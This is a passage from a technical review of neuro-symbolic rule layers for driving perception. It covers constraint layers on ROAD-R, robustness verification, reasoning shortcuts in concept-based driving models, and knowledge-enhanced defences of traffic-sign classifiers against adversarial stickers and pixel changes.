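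The success of the sequential model qualifies the ROAD-R study's conclusion that detectors cannot learn the rules from data alone. The study's six detectors score the 41 labels in parallel, so a high score for "red" does not make "green" less likely in their output stage. A model that receives its own answer for "red" as input before predicting "green" can learn that the two exclude each other. It still cannot guarantee that its predictions follow the rules, and Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest adding an exact solver. They tested artificial inputs, not video, but they consider the ROAD-R rules very simple, so a sequential detector might well learn most of them.

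Labels are only part of what a car has to get right. It also has to predict positions, which vary continuously, and its rules take forms such as "stay on the road" and "do not drive through a building". Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction*, argue that a penalty during training is not enough in such cases, because even a 0.001% chance of a violation can be unacceptable. Their layer applies the zeroing and rescaling described earlier for labels to a probability density q over positions y:

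p(y) = q(y) × [1 if y satisfies the rules, otherwise 0] / (total probability that q gives to allowed positions)

They illustrate the rules with a square with sides of length 2 that contains a forbidden triangle of area 0.5. If q is uniform over the square, its density is 0.25 everywhere, and the allowed part has probability 3.5 / 4 = 0.875. The layer therefore sets the density to 0 inside the triangle and raises it to 0.25 / 0.875 ≈ 0.286 in the rest of the square.

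Calculating the total takes a lot of computation for complicated shapes. Kurscheidt and colleagues build q from polynomials and cut the allowed region into simple pieces so that they can integrate exactly. They do this once before training and reuse the result for every image. In one test, they marked the buildings and obstacles on the maps by hand, then predicted movements in drone videos. The guarantee covers only what is on the map, so the layer can still predict a path through a parked van that nobody has marked.

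### Verifying the rules when the image changes

A layer that guarantees that the output satisfies the rules still does so if somebody alters the image. No alteration can make it report that a traffic light is both red and green, but an alteration could change its answer from red to green, because either answer satisfies the rules. Without such a layer, an alteration could also make a system break rules that it satisfied on the original image.

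Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, tried to prove that this cannot happen under small changes. They used frames from ROAD-R but replaced its 243 requirements with two rules of their own. The first is that the vehicle must brake if there is a red light or a car stopped in front. The second is that it must always either brake or accelerate, but not both. One small network detects the light and the car, and another chooses the action.

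The rules turn the networks' outputs into a probability of compliance. Suppose the action network gives braking a probability of 0.7 and accelerating 0.3, while the other network gives a red light 0.6 and a car in front 0.8. Braking satisfies both rules whatever is ahead. Accelerating satisfies them only if there is neither a red light nor a car in front, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The probability of compliance is therefore 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.724. Manginas and colleagues call a frame robust if this probability stays above 0.5 whenever each pixel value changes by at most a small amount ε.

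There are too many of these images to test one by one, so the method replaces each pixel with a range of values and calculates, layer by layer, the range that each output could take. If small changes could lower "brake" to 0.45 and raise "red light" to 0.7 and "car in front" to 0.9, compliance could fall to 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.47, and the frame would fail. The method deliberately overestimates the ranges to keep the calculation fast. A frame that passes is therefore certain to be robust, but one that fails may be robust too.

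The two networks were 97.2% and 96.3% accurate on ordinary test frames. The share of frames that passed the verification fell quickly as ε grew:

| Largest change per pixel (ε) | Frames proved robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0.00% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the largest change in the table is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image (0.004). So the proofs do not yet cover even the smallest change that could occur in a stored image, let alone glare or snow. The main achievement is speed, since verifying each frame took about 0.09 seconds, while an exact method needed 314 seconds to verify a network that reads a single handwritten digit. Manginas and colleagues expect that training the networks with verification in mind would let the proofs cover much larger changes.

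Even a proof for realistic changes would not rule out unsafe actions, because the rules check the chosen action against what the system detects, not against what is on the road. If the first network fails to detect a red light and the second accelerates, both rules still hold.

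## Driving models that obey the rules but misread the scene

The ROAD-R detectors learned from boxes that annotators had labelled for everything the rules mention. Such labels are expensive, so many systems that combine a network with rules learn only from the final answer, such as whether the car should stop. The network then has to learn what a red light or a pedestrian looks like without labels for either.

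BDD-OIA, a driving data set from 2020, is a common test of this approach. Annotators labelled about 22,500 dashcam frames with the actions open to the car (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right) and the reasons for them, chosen from 21 *concepts* such as a red light, a person in the way or a solid line on the left. In the usual set-up, a network estimates the probability of each concept, and fixed rules turn these probabilities into actions. Training uses the action labels alone, and the concept labels are used only afterwards, to check what the network has learned.

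### Stopping for the wrong reason

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reduces the BDD-OIA rules to one: the car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise it may go. In the paper's example, the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2. If the two are independent, the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92.

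Now suppose the frame shows a pedestrian and no traffic light. "Stop" is still the right answer, so training pushes the probability of stopping from 0.92 towards 1. A small increase in "red light" raises that probability by 0.8 times the increase, while the same increase in "pedestrian" raises it by only 0.1 times the increase. Training therefore mainly raises the probability of "red light", which is wrong.

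A network trained like this may end up swapping the two concepts. It may also merge them, reporting a red light in both cases and never a pedestrian. Either way it chooses the right action in every scene, so more frames with action labels can't expose the error, even if they cover every combination of pedestrians and lights. The error appears only when a rule treats the two concepts differently. Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing the network in an ambulance, which may cross a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road:

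| Scene | Right action, ordinary rule | Right action, emergency | Swapped concepts, emergency | Merged concepts, emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Stop | Go | Stop | Go |
| Both | Stop | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Neither | Go | Go | Go | Go |

If the network swaps the concepts of pedestrian and red light, the ambulance waits at a red light when the crossing is empty and drives on when somebody is in the road. If the network merges the two concepts, the ambulance never stops for anyone. In both cases, the ambulance follows the emergency rule, given the network's output.

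The confusion also does harm before any rule changes. If the car stops for a pedestrian but gives a red light as the reason, the explanation will mislead an engineer who reads it. Marconato and colleagues think such models can still be useful, because a confused model can be as accurate as a correct one if only the action matters and the rules and conditions stay the same.

### What makes a shortcut possible

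Write f(x) for the concepts that the network finds in image x, f*(x) for the concepts that are really there, and β for the rules that turn concepts into an action. The network has taken a *reasoning shortcut* if

β(f(x)) = β(f*(x)) for every training image x, but f(x) ≠ f*(x) for some of them.

Marconato and colleagues prove that, when the rules are correct and complete, a model reaches the best possible score on the action labels exactly when the first part holds. Training on actions doesn't test the second part. A shortcut is possible if the rules give the same action for different combinations of concepts and the network is flexible enough to learn the wrong reading. Whether one is possible also depends on which combinations the training data contain and what else the loss rewards.

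Even the simplified driving rule allows many misreadings. Three combinations mean "stop": a pedestrian, a red light, or both. A network could read each of the three as any of the three without changing the action, which gives 3³ = 27 possible readings, 26 of them wrong. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026) analysed the full BDD-OIA rules. One of the 21 concepts, a clear road, follows from four others, so 20 are free to vary. Their 1,048,576 combinations lead to only eight different sets of actions. Stopping with no turn allowed results from 812,250 combinations, and even the rarest set of actions results from 294.

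*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* counts shortcuts in a smaller example. Suppose a network sorts images of handwritten digits into four groups, A, B, C and D, which really show 0, 1, 2 and 3. It has to learn which digit each group shows, using each digit once, from two facts:

A + D = 3 and B + C = 3

Either A and D are 0 and 3 in some order and B and C are 1 and 2 in some order, or the two pairs of values are swapped. Each case allows four assignments. Of the eight in total, one is intended and seven are shortcuts. If someone labels B as 1, C must be 2, and only the order of A and D remains open. Labelling A as 0 then means D must be 3. A single label cannot be enough, because it has only four possible values and there are eight assignments to tell apart.

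The same paper counted shortcuts in tasks from rsbench, a suite published in 2024 for studying them, which includes BDD-OIA. The search stopped at 10,000:

| Task | Concepts to assign | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if each name is used once |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half (adding digits from 0 to 4) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd (adding digits, few pairs) | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (patterns of shapes) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 |
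| CLE4EVR (comparing two objects) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |

Forbidding the network to use a name twice takes no extra work and removes most shortcuts in the digit tasks, but it doesn't noticeably help with driving. Removing all the shortcuts from BDD-OIA required fixing the meaning of all 21 concepts, which is the labelling this approach was supposed to avoid.

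The driving counts call for some caution because they rest on a handful of invented examples per task, and real training data would rule out some of the shortcuts. The paper also reports that no strategy could repair SDD-OIA, a synthetic counterpart of BDD-OIA, within 100 steps. This is puzzling because each step of its main method fixes one more concept, so after 21 steps there should be no concepts left to confuse.

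### How often trained models get the concepts wrong

These counts include every mistake the rules permit, whether or not networks make it in practice. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) trained several systems on three rsbench tasks. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the network receives two handwritten digits and is trained only on their sum. The training data contain 16 of the 100 possible pairs, and the even digits occur only in 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. A network that misreads every even digit can still get all four sums right, by reading both 0 and 6 as 3, both 2 and 8 as 5, and 4 as 7.

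| Method | Digits read correctly | Sums correct |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 8% | 87% |
| CCN+ | 3% | 92% |
| Semantic Loss | 8% | 99% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 13% | 61% |

DeepProbLog is the clearest case because it computes the probability of each answer from the probabilities of the concepts, so its sums depend on the digits it reads. The Semantic Loss is a penalty during training, and the network predicts the sum with a separate output, so its 99% does not have to depend on the digits.

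Kand-Logic, this experiment's version of the Kandinsky task, is a weaker example. The systems read only 35–39% of the shapes and colours correctly, and their answers to a yes-or-no question were right just 50% of the time. They had failed to learn the task, rather than finding a shortcut to the right answers.

On BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog chose the right actions with an accuracy of 77%, but its F1 for the concepts was only 0.08. Its concept accuracy of 62% is also poor. The average concept applies to about 12% of the training frames, so a model that always predicted that every concept was absent would be right about 88% of the time. DeepProbLog also got 23% of the actions wrong, so some of its concept errors are presumably ordinary mistakes and not shortcuts.

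The concept labels are also an imperfect ground truth. Annotators recorded only the reasons for an action, not everything in view. If pedestrians cross in front of a car that is waiting at a red light, the frame may carry the label "red light" but not "person", and a network that correctly detects the pedestrians loses points. Other labels refer to something that has already left the frame, such as a cyclist who passed a moment earlier. And "person" applies to only 116 of the 16,080 training frames, so even a network trained directly on the concept labels would have few examples of people to learn from.

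### Labels and prototypes

Labelling some of the concepts does not always fix the problem. In MNIST-EvenOdd, Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled every image of the digits 4 and 9, but the F1 for digits was still only 0.01 to 0.22, depending on the method, because the network could still confuse the other eight digits. Adding a term that rewards the network for using all the digits raised the F1 to 0.96 for DeepProbLog and 0.98 for Logic Tensor Networks, but only to 0.31 for the Semantic Loss.

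Their own method needs just one labelled image per digit. A network converts each image into a list of numbers, and the average list for the labelled examples of a concept becomes that concept's *prototype*. A new image with the list z then gets

P(concept c) = exp(−dist(z, c)²) / Σ exp(−dist(z, k)²) over all competing concepts k

where dist(z, c) is the distance from z to the prototype of c. Suppose that an image has a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for "pedestrian" and 3 from the one for "no pedestrian". The probability of a pedestrian is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³), or about 0.88. If the image breaks a rule during training, the correction depends partly on which prototypes it already resembles. In an ordinary network, the correction for an unlabelled image depends only on the broken rule.

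On MNIST-EvenOdd this worked very well, with a digit F1 of 0.95–0.98 for every method tested. The design matters as well as the extra labels, since ordinary networks trained on altered copies of the same ten images before learning the sums reached only 0.22–0.55. On Kand-Logic, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 0.25 to 0.94 and its final-answer accuracy from 50% to 99%. But they needed a labelled example of every concept. The F1 fell to 0.65 with one concept left unlabelled and to 0.42 with two.

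For BDD-OIA, Andolfi and Giunchiglia used the concept labels of 126 frames, less than 1% of the training set. They compared prototypes with two ordinary uses of the same labels:

| DeepProbLog with | Concept F1 | Concept collapse | Action accuracy | Action F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Concept labels before training | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Concept labels during training | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
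| Prototypes | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

Concept collapse measures how far the model merges different concepts into one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Prototypes more than halved it, a much larger change than the variation between runs. The F1 for concepts doubled to 0.16, which is still very low, and it varied by about 0.15, so the improvement may be partly chance. Action accuracy fell by 14 points. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from shortcuts, but confusing fewer concepts does not make a car safer if it chooses the wrong action more often. Using the labels during training looks like the better trade-off, because it lowered action accuracy by only one point and still reduced the collapse considerably.

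The theory behind prototypes helps explain the difference between digits and traffic. Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that one example per concept can rule out as many shortcuts as labelling every occurrence, if all images of a concept lie closest to the same prototype. Handwritten sevens look broadly alike, but obstacles on a road vary too much for six or so examples per concept to represent them well. The prototypes did have one clear advantage on BDD-OIA, because the ordinary network's concepts got much worse as the researchers added more frames with action labels only, while the prototype model's concepts stayed about the same.

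Other remedies change what the network has to learn. In the ambulance example, training on both the ordinary and the emergency rule would expose the swapped and merged concepts, because they would cause wrong actions. This requires collecting frames from emergencies but no concept labels. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* ties each network output to exactly one statement in the rules and reports significantly fewer shortcuts, though only on digit tasks.

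When a model learns new concepts, its old ones also need protection. If its concept of "red light" already includes pedestrians, that concept may later expand to include stop signs. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, 2023) therefore combines a few concept labels with a penalty for changing the concepts that the model assigned to earlier images. The labels need to come first, because preserving concepts is useful only if they are right.

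### Reporting that a concept is ambiguous

If the labels are not enough to determine what a concept means, a model could at least flag the ambiguity. BEARS, a method from 2024, uses Bayesian estimation to do this. According to Andolfi and Giunchiglia, it informs the user when the model is using a shortcut and helps to choose which images to label, but it doesn't try to avoid shortcuts.

Most networks of this type cannot express the ambiguity properly, because they give each concept a separate probability and treat the concepts as independent. Suppose a frame contains one reason to stop, and the training data don't determine whether it is a pedestrian or a red light. To reflect that ambiguity, the network should give each a probability of 0.5. But the rule then computes the probability of "stop" as 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, when it should be 1. Training penalises the missing 0.25, and the network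 can remove the penalty by becoming certain of either concept, including the wrong one. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* cites a 2025 proof that this independence assumption keeps models from representing their uncertainty correctly.

A group of networks can avoid the problem. If one network detects a pedestrian with full confidence and another detects a red light with full confidence, both predict "stop", so the group has full confidence in the action. Their average probability for each concept is only 0.5, which shows that they disagree about the reason. In an emergency, the network that detected a red light would let an ambulance go and the one that detected a pedestrian would stop it, so a cautious planner would stop. A single network that had swapped the two concepts would have driven on with full confidence.

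This shows the ambiguity but doesn't resolve it, and it works only if the networks have learned different readings. If they all make the same mistake, their average looks confident. Disagreement also helps in deciding what to label. In the example with four groups of digits, two questions, each about a group on which the remaining assignments disagree, are enough to identify the right assignment.

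### The dispute over symmetry

Training several networks to check whether a task is ambiguous takes time, so a measure based on the rules alone would be useful. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* traces shortcuts to symmetries, which are relabellings that turn every valid assignment into another valid one. In its digit example, swapping 1 and 2 everywhere is a symmetry because both equations still hold. Researchers can treat two shortcuts as the same mistake under different labels if symmetries turn one into the other.

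Xu objects that this definition does not fit four of the rsbench tasks it was meant to explain, including BDD-OIA. The definition applies one relabelling to every concept, so all concepts must share the same set of values. In CLE4EVR, two objects must match in colour, shape and material. The default version has two colours, three shapes and two materials, so a relabelling that exchanges red and blue cannot be applied to shape.

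Xu tried to make the definition fit by numbering the values of each attribute and adding dummy values until every attribute had three. The rule has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 solutions, which form 66 pairs. With the padding, symmetries connected only six pairs and left 60 (90.91%) unexplained. The padded result also changed with the order in which the configuration file listed the shapes. When Xu gave each attribute its own relabelling instead, symmetries connected all 66 pairs.

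This is a fair warning about careless use of the definition, but it doesn't refute the original study. Padding is Xu's guess at what a practitioner would do, and Xu does not claim that the published shortcut counts are wrong. Another simple translation, which marks each value with its attribute, also explains every pair.

On BDD-OIA, even Xu's corrected measure explains almost none of the alternative concept combinations. For every set of actions, the only symmetry is switching the concept "follow traffic" on or off, which never changes the action. The rarest set has 294 combinations, so each has 293 alternatives, and the symmetry explains only one of them. That leaves 99.66% unexplained for the rarest set and 99.9999% for the most common. The unexplained cases include confusing pedestrians with red lights.

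Xu's definition of the measure explains that last result. The measure lets each concept exchange its own values, true and false, but does not let two concepts be swapped with each other, so it misses the confusion when a network swaps pedestrians and red lights. These two concepts are clearly symmetric, at least in the simplified rule.

In two experiments that did not involve driving, Xu also tested whether the theory predicts the mistakes of trained networks. On digit arithmetic, all 94 shortcuts occurred when the product was zero, the only answer for which the theory predicted them. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of zero, the shortcuts shifted accordingly. But it is obvious without a theory of symmetry that misreading the other digit is harmless when one digit is zero. Random, independent reading errors would also have concentrated in those cases, at about 6.2 per run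 compared with the 9.4 that Xu observed. In the second experiment, based on CLE4EVR, all 20,223 errors that left the answer unchanged matched the theory, but any such error would have matched because symmetries connect all the solutions of that rule.

Engineers may find a simpler test in the original paper more useful. It checks whether exchanging two concept names can leave every rule satisfied, and it would flag the pedestrian and the red light. Rules that pass this test can still let a model confuse three concepts, taking the first for the second, the second for the third and the third for the first. Suppose three outputs should be 0, 1 and 2, and the rules only require each to be one more than the last, with 0 following 2. Exchanging any two digits breaks a rule, but 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 satisfy them all.

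## Shape and colour rules for traffic signs under attack

People can usually read a stop sign with a few stickers on it, but the right stickers can make a neural network mistake it for another sign. Researchers call an image altered to mislead a network an *adversarial example*. The alteration can be a visible object or a change to the pixels that is too small for a person to notice. A common defence is to train the network on altered images, but this mainly protects it against the kind of alteration used in training.

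Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, used background knowledge instead. Their system, KEMLP, adds *auxiliary detectors* to a sign classifier. These are separate models that each recognise a property, such as an octagonal shape, which a rule links to the classifier's answer. Each detector learns from labels for its own property, so it has less opportunity for reasoning shortcuts than the driving models that learned only from the right action. If the classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the octagon detector can contradict it.

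### Sufficient and necessary conditions

Gürel and colleagues call a rule *permissive* if it gives a sufficient condition, such as "If the sign is an octagon, it is a stop sign", and *preventative* if it gives a necessary condition, such as "If it is a stop sign, it is an octagon". Both examples are true, but the permissive rule can only count in favour of "stop sign", because it does not apply to signs that are not octagons. The preventative rule can only count against "stop sign", which it does when the sign is not an octagon.

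For each type of sign, KEMLP calculates

P(o) ∝ exp( b(o) + w₀ × [o = s₀] + Σ wᵢ × [sᵢ ⇒ o] + Σ wⱼ × [o ⇒ sⱼ] )

Here o is 1 for "stop sign" and 0 for "other sign", and s₀ is the main model's answer. The answers sᵢ come from the detectors behind the permissive rules, and sⱼ from those behind the preventative rules. A bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The weights w set how much each model counts, and b(o) adjusts for how common the sign is.

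Suppose stickers make the main model answer "other sign" for a real stop sign, while both octagon detectors find an octagon. With invented weights of 1.5 for the main model and 2.5 for each rule, and b(o) at 0, the scores are:

| Contribution | "Stop sign" | "Other sign" |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0 | 1.5 |
| If octagon, then stop sign | 2.5 | 0 |
| If stop sign, then octagon | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5.0 | 4.0 |

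The probability of a stop sign is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁴), or 73%. The preventative rule holds for either answer, so the correction comes from the permissive rule alone. If somebody instead alters a round speed-limit sign so that the main model classifies it as a stop sign, the detectors find no octagon. The permissive rule then holds for either answer, and the preventative rule lowers the probability of a stop sign to 27%.

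The permissive and preventative rules use separate octagon detectors because they are vulnerable to different errors. A false detection could lead the permissive rule to turn another sign into a stop sign, while a missed octagon could lead the preventative rule to suppress a real stop sign. Gürel and colleagues therefore trained each detector with a much larger penalty for the error that matters more to its rule.

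KEMLP learns its weights from examples. The main model is almost perfect on ordinary images, so training only on these would give it too much weight for the detectors ever to overrule it. The researchers therefore flipped the main model's answer at random in some of the training examples. The share of flipped answers reflects how often they expect an attack, so it is a kind of prior.

The system covers 12 of the 43 types of sign in GTSRB, a German data set, with 24 rules and 18 auxiliary detectors. Some of the permissive rules hold only among these 12. For example, the border is enough to identify the roadworks sign in this set, but other German warning signs have the same red triangle. Covering all 43 types would require many more detectors for what is inside the border, so Gürel and colleagues chose the smaller set.

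### A guarantee that depends on independent errors

Gürel and colleagues also calculate how accurate a system of this kind must be in a simplified case. It has n detectors behind permissive rules and n behind preventative rules, all equally reliable. Each intervenes with probability α when it should and with probability ε when it should not. A permissive detector intervenes by finding its property, and a preventative one by failing to find it. The main model is always right on ordinary images and always wrong on altered ones, while the detectors work equally well on both. The published bound is

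accuracy ≥ 1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²)

For a few values, this gives:

| Reliability of each detector | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.6, ε = 0.4 | 8% | 21% | 55% |
| α = 0.8, ε = 0.2 | 51% | 88% | 99.9% |
| α = 0.9, ε = 0.1 | 72% | 98% | over 99.99% |

The exponent appears to be twice as large as it should be. The proof uses an inequality that adds up the influence of every detector, but the proof counts only n detectors when there are 2n. For α = 0.6, ε = 0.4 and n = 100, the published lower bound is 99.97%, while a direct calculation gives about 99.8%. Without the factor of 2, the middle row of the table becomes 30%, 66% and 97%. The main conclusion still holds, because many weak detectors can still make a reliable system.

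That conclusion assumes that the detectors err independently. Suppose 20 detectors each vote for the right answer 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 99.8% of the time. If they all fail on the same images, the vote is right only 80% of the time, no better than a single detector.

KEMLP's detectors are not fully independent. All of them first use the same conventional algorithm to cut the sign out of the picture, so if snow hides the edge of a stop sign, both octagon detectors receive the same bad outline. Each type of sign also has only one rule of each kind, so n is 1. With n this small, the bound guarantees little even when the detectors are quite good, so it can't explain KEMLP's strong results in practice.

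### Forty stop signs

For the main test, Gürel and colleagues took 40 images of stop signs and stickers from a 2018 study, which had designed the stickers to fool the same main model. They pasted the stickers on digitally, without testing different viewing angles or light. The table gives the share of signs that the system recognised, with several versions of the main model:

| Training of the main model | Ordinary signs, alone | Ordinary signs, with KEMLP | Altered signs, alone | Altered signs, with KEMLP |
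|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 100% | 5% | 87.5% |
| On pixel changes of up to 8 brightness levels | 97.5% | 100% | 37.5% | 90% |
| On pixel changes of up to 32 levels | 62.5% | 100% | 32.5% | 90% |
| On misleading patches of 5 × 5 pixels | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| On misleading patches of 7 × 7 pixels | 57.5% | 100% | 32.5% | 100% |

With standard training, the number of altered signs recognised rose from 2 to 35 out of 40. This is a large improvement, but the attack targeted only the main model. The octagon detectors discard everything inside the border, where the stickers are, so the rules relied on evidence that the attack had left almost untouched. An attacker who knew about the detectors could try to mislead them too.

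The model trained on small patches recognised 36 of the 40 altered signs without any rules, and KEMLP added the other four. So if the designers know what kind of attack to expect, suitable training can achieve most of the gain. But the rules also help against other attacks. On a larger test with 12 types of sign, the same patch-trained model scored only 28.8% against small changes of up to 8 brightness levels across the whole image. KEMLP raised this to 68.0%.

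In the larger test, which had 3,888 images, KEMLP with standard training raised accuracy from 43.1% to 71.8% under the same pixel changes, but lowered it from 99.4% to 98.3% on ordinary images. Mistakes on ordinary images therefore rose from about 24 to 67, so if attacks are very rare, KEMLP would cause more mistakes than it prevents. Still, it compared well with training on altered images. A model trained on changes of up to 16 levels, without KEMLP, reached 71.9% on the altered images but only 84.5% on ordinary ones.

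Gürel and colleagues could not compute an attack on the whole system directly, because the outline-cutting algorithm provides no gradient. Instead, they trained a network to imitate KEMLP and used that network to design the alterations. Under changes of up to 8 levels, KEMLP scored 76.2%, compared with 60.5% for the main model alone. The imitation may not reproduce the weaknesses of the border detectors, so a direct attack on them would be a harder test.

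The results also favour KEMLP slightly because the researchers tried 11 settings for the expected share of attacks and reported the best. The rules did not always help. In one test with large pixel changes, a main model trained to resist such changes fell from 73.2% to 70.5% accuracy when the researchers added KEMLP. The detectors were presumably less reliable than the model they were correcting.

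### Markov logic networks

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CARE*, extended the idea to far more rules. Their system expresses the rules as a *Markov logic network*, which gives a probability to every combination of true and false statements:

P(t₁, …, t_L) = (1/Z) × exp( Σ w_f × f(t₁, …, t_L) )

Each t is a statement, such as "this is a panda" or "this is furry". For each rule, f is 1 if the combination satisfies it and 0 if not, w_f is the rule's weight, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. In Probabilistic Soft Logic, which Adilova and colleagues used for street scenes, rules also have weights, but statements can be partly true.

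Suppose an attack on a picture of a dolphin makes the main model give "panda" a probability of 0.7, while a separate detector gives "furry" only 0.1. The rule "if panda, then furry" has a weight of 2, so breaking it makes a combination e², or about 7.4, times less likely relative to the others:

| Combination | Detectors alone | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Panda, furry | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Panda, not furry | 0.63 | 0.19 |
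| Not a panda, furry | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Not a panda, not furry | 0.27 | 0.59 |

The rule lowers the probability of "panda" from 0.70 to 0.34. It also raises the probability of "furry" from 0.10 to 0.22, although the furriness detector was right.

Real systems have too many combinations to list. For its animal test, CARE uses 163 statements: 50 animals, 85 attributes and 28 broader categories such as "big cat". It therefore approximates the calculation with a second neural network, in which each statement is a node and the rules determine which nodes are connected. This network trains on both the rules and the correct labels, which makes it harder to tell how much the rules contribute.

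### What certified robustness measures

KEMLP's results cover only the attacks it was tested against, and a different attack might do better. *Certified robustness*, by contrast, is a guarantee that no change to an image up to a given size, called the radius, can alter the system's answer. The certified accuracy at a radius is the share of test images that the system answers correctly with a guarantee of at least that radius.

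The range calculations used on ROAD-R are one way to obtain such a guarantee. Zhang and colleagues used another, *randomised smoothing*, which adds random noise to thousands of copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If this answer has probability p₁ under the noise and the runner-up has p₂, the radius is

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 1, a radius of 2.0 requires the leading answer to win about 97.7% of the time if the runner-up gets the rest. Because the system estimates these probabilities from a sample, each guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence and not with certainty.

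The radius is the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values. If these values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, a radius of 2.0 allows every value in one of the animal pictures to change by about 0.005, or one pixel to turn from black to white. Such guarantees therefore don't cover stickers, but they cover every change within the radius, including changes aimed at the auxiliary detectors, because Zhang and colleagues apply the noise to the whole system.

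Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, first bound how far an attack can move each detector's probability and then, as in the ROAD-R verification, work out the worst effect on the final answer. In the panda example, an attack that could also raise "furry" from 0.1 to 0.4 could raise the probability of a panda from 0.34 to 0.53, so the system would answer "panda". The second step is hard in general because it takes at least as much computation as exact inference in the same network.

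### Why animals and words gained more than signs

Zhang and colleagues compared CARE with methods that do not use rules:

| Task | Rules | Radius | Best comparison method | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kinds of animal | 1,590 | 2.0 | 36.0% | 61.8% |
| 50 five-letter words | 1,050 | 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| 12 German traffic signs | 58 | 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |

The test on signs had 486 images, so the gain there is about five images. Less room for improvement cannot be the main reason the gain was small, because at a radius of 1.2 the best comparison method certified only 51.6% of the signs and CARE certified 51.9%.

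The number of separate clues is a more convincing explanation. The average animal has 31 attribute rules, so an attack has to change many attributes before they support the wrong animal. Any three of a word's five letters are enough to identify it among the 50 words. In one set-up with noise, a letter model read 72.0% of letters correctly, while a whole-word model read 48.6% of words correctly. If the letter errors were independent, at least three of the five letters would be correct 86% of the time. CARE, which combines the letters with the whole-word model, reached 97.0%.

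Each type of sign has fewer than five rules on average, and the sign detectors probably share weaknesses. In CARE, every sign detector is the same kind of network as the main model and receives the same small image, so an alteration that hides the octagon from one may well hide it from the other. KEMLP's border detectors, by contrast, receive only the outline. Even when Zhang and colleagues attacked only the main sign model, CARE had a small advantage in a typical test, scoring 79.8% against 78.0% for a group of networks without rules. On animals, attacking one of 12 detectors misled only a few of the others.

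CARE's accuracy on words depends heavily on its letter detectors staying reliable. In one test that attacked only the word model, CARE kept an accuracy of 80.2%. When the attack also targeted the letter detectors, CARE's best accuracy was 58.6%. That is still far above the 25.0% of the best word model alone, but taking the knowledge into account let the attacker lower CARE's accuracy by over 20 more points.

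### Separating the rules from the extra models

CARE has many more models than an ordinary classifier, and more training labels. Zhang and colleagues tested several simpler systems on the animals to find out which of these matters. At a radius of 2.0 and the strongest noise, they certified:

| System | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| Main model alone | 22.8% |
| Six main models combined | 26.8% |
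| Main model also trained to predict the attributes and categories | 34.0% |
| All of CARE's detectors, joined by a linear classifier | 34.0–36.4% |
| CARE with 10 auxiliary detectors | 29.2% |
| CARE with 50 auxiliary detectors | 49.0% |
| CARE with all 113 auxiliary detectors | 59.2–61.8% |

The ranges cover main models trained in different ways. Adding more copies of the main model did not help much. In a separate test, going from 3 to 30 copies added at most about two points. The auxiliary detectors helped much more, but each new detector also brought new rules, so the last three rows combine the effects of both.

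The linear classifier receives the same detector outputs as CARE but no rules, and it scored about 25 points lower. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is necessary. One weakness of the comparison is that CARE joins the detectors with a larger, non-linear network that also learned from the labels, and nobody tested such a network without the rules.

Second, the linear classifier did worse than one of its own inputs. With no radius required, it got at most 52.8% of answers right, while the main model with standard noise training got 59.6%. A well-trained combination that included this main model could have matched it by ignoring the other inputs. Third, the published results for one version of the linear classifier are identical, at every radius and noise level, to those for the main model trained on the additional labels. Two different systems are unlikely to match so exactly,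 so one set of numbers was probably copied by mistake.

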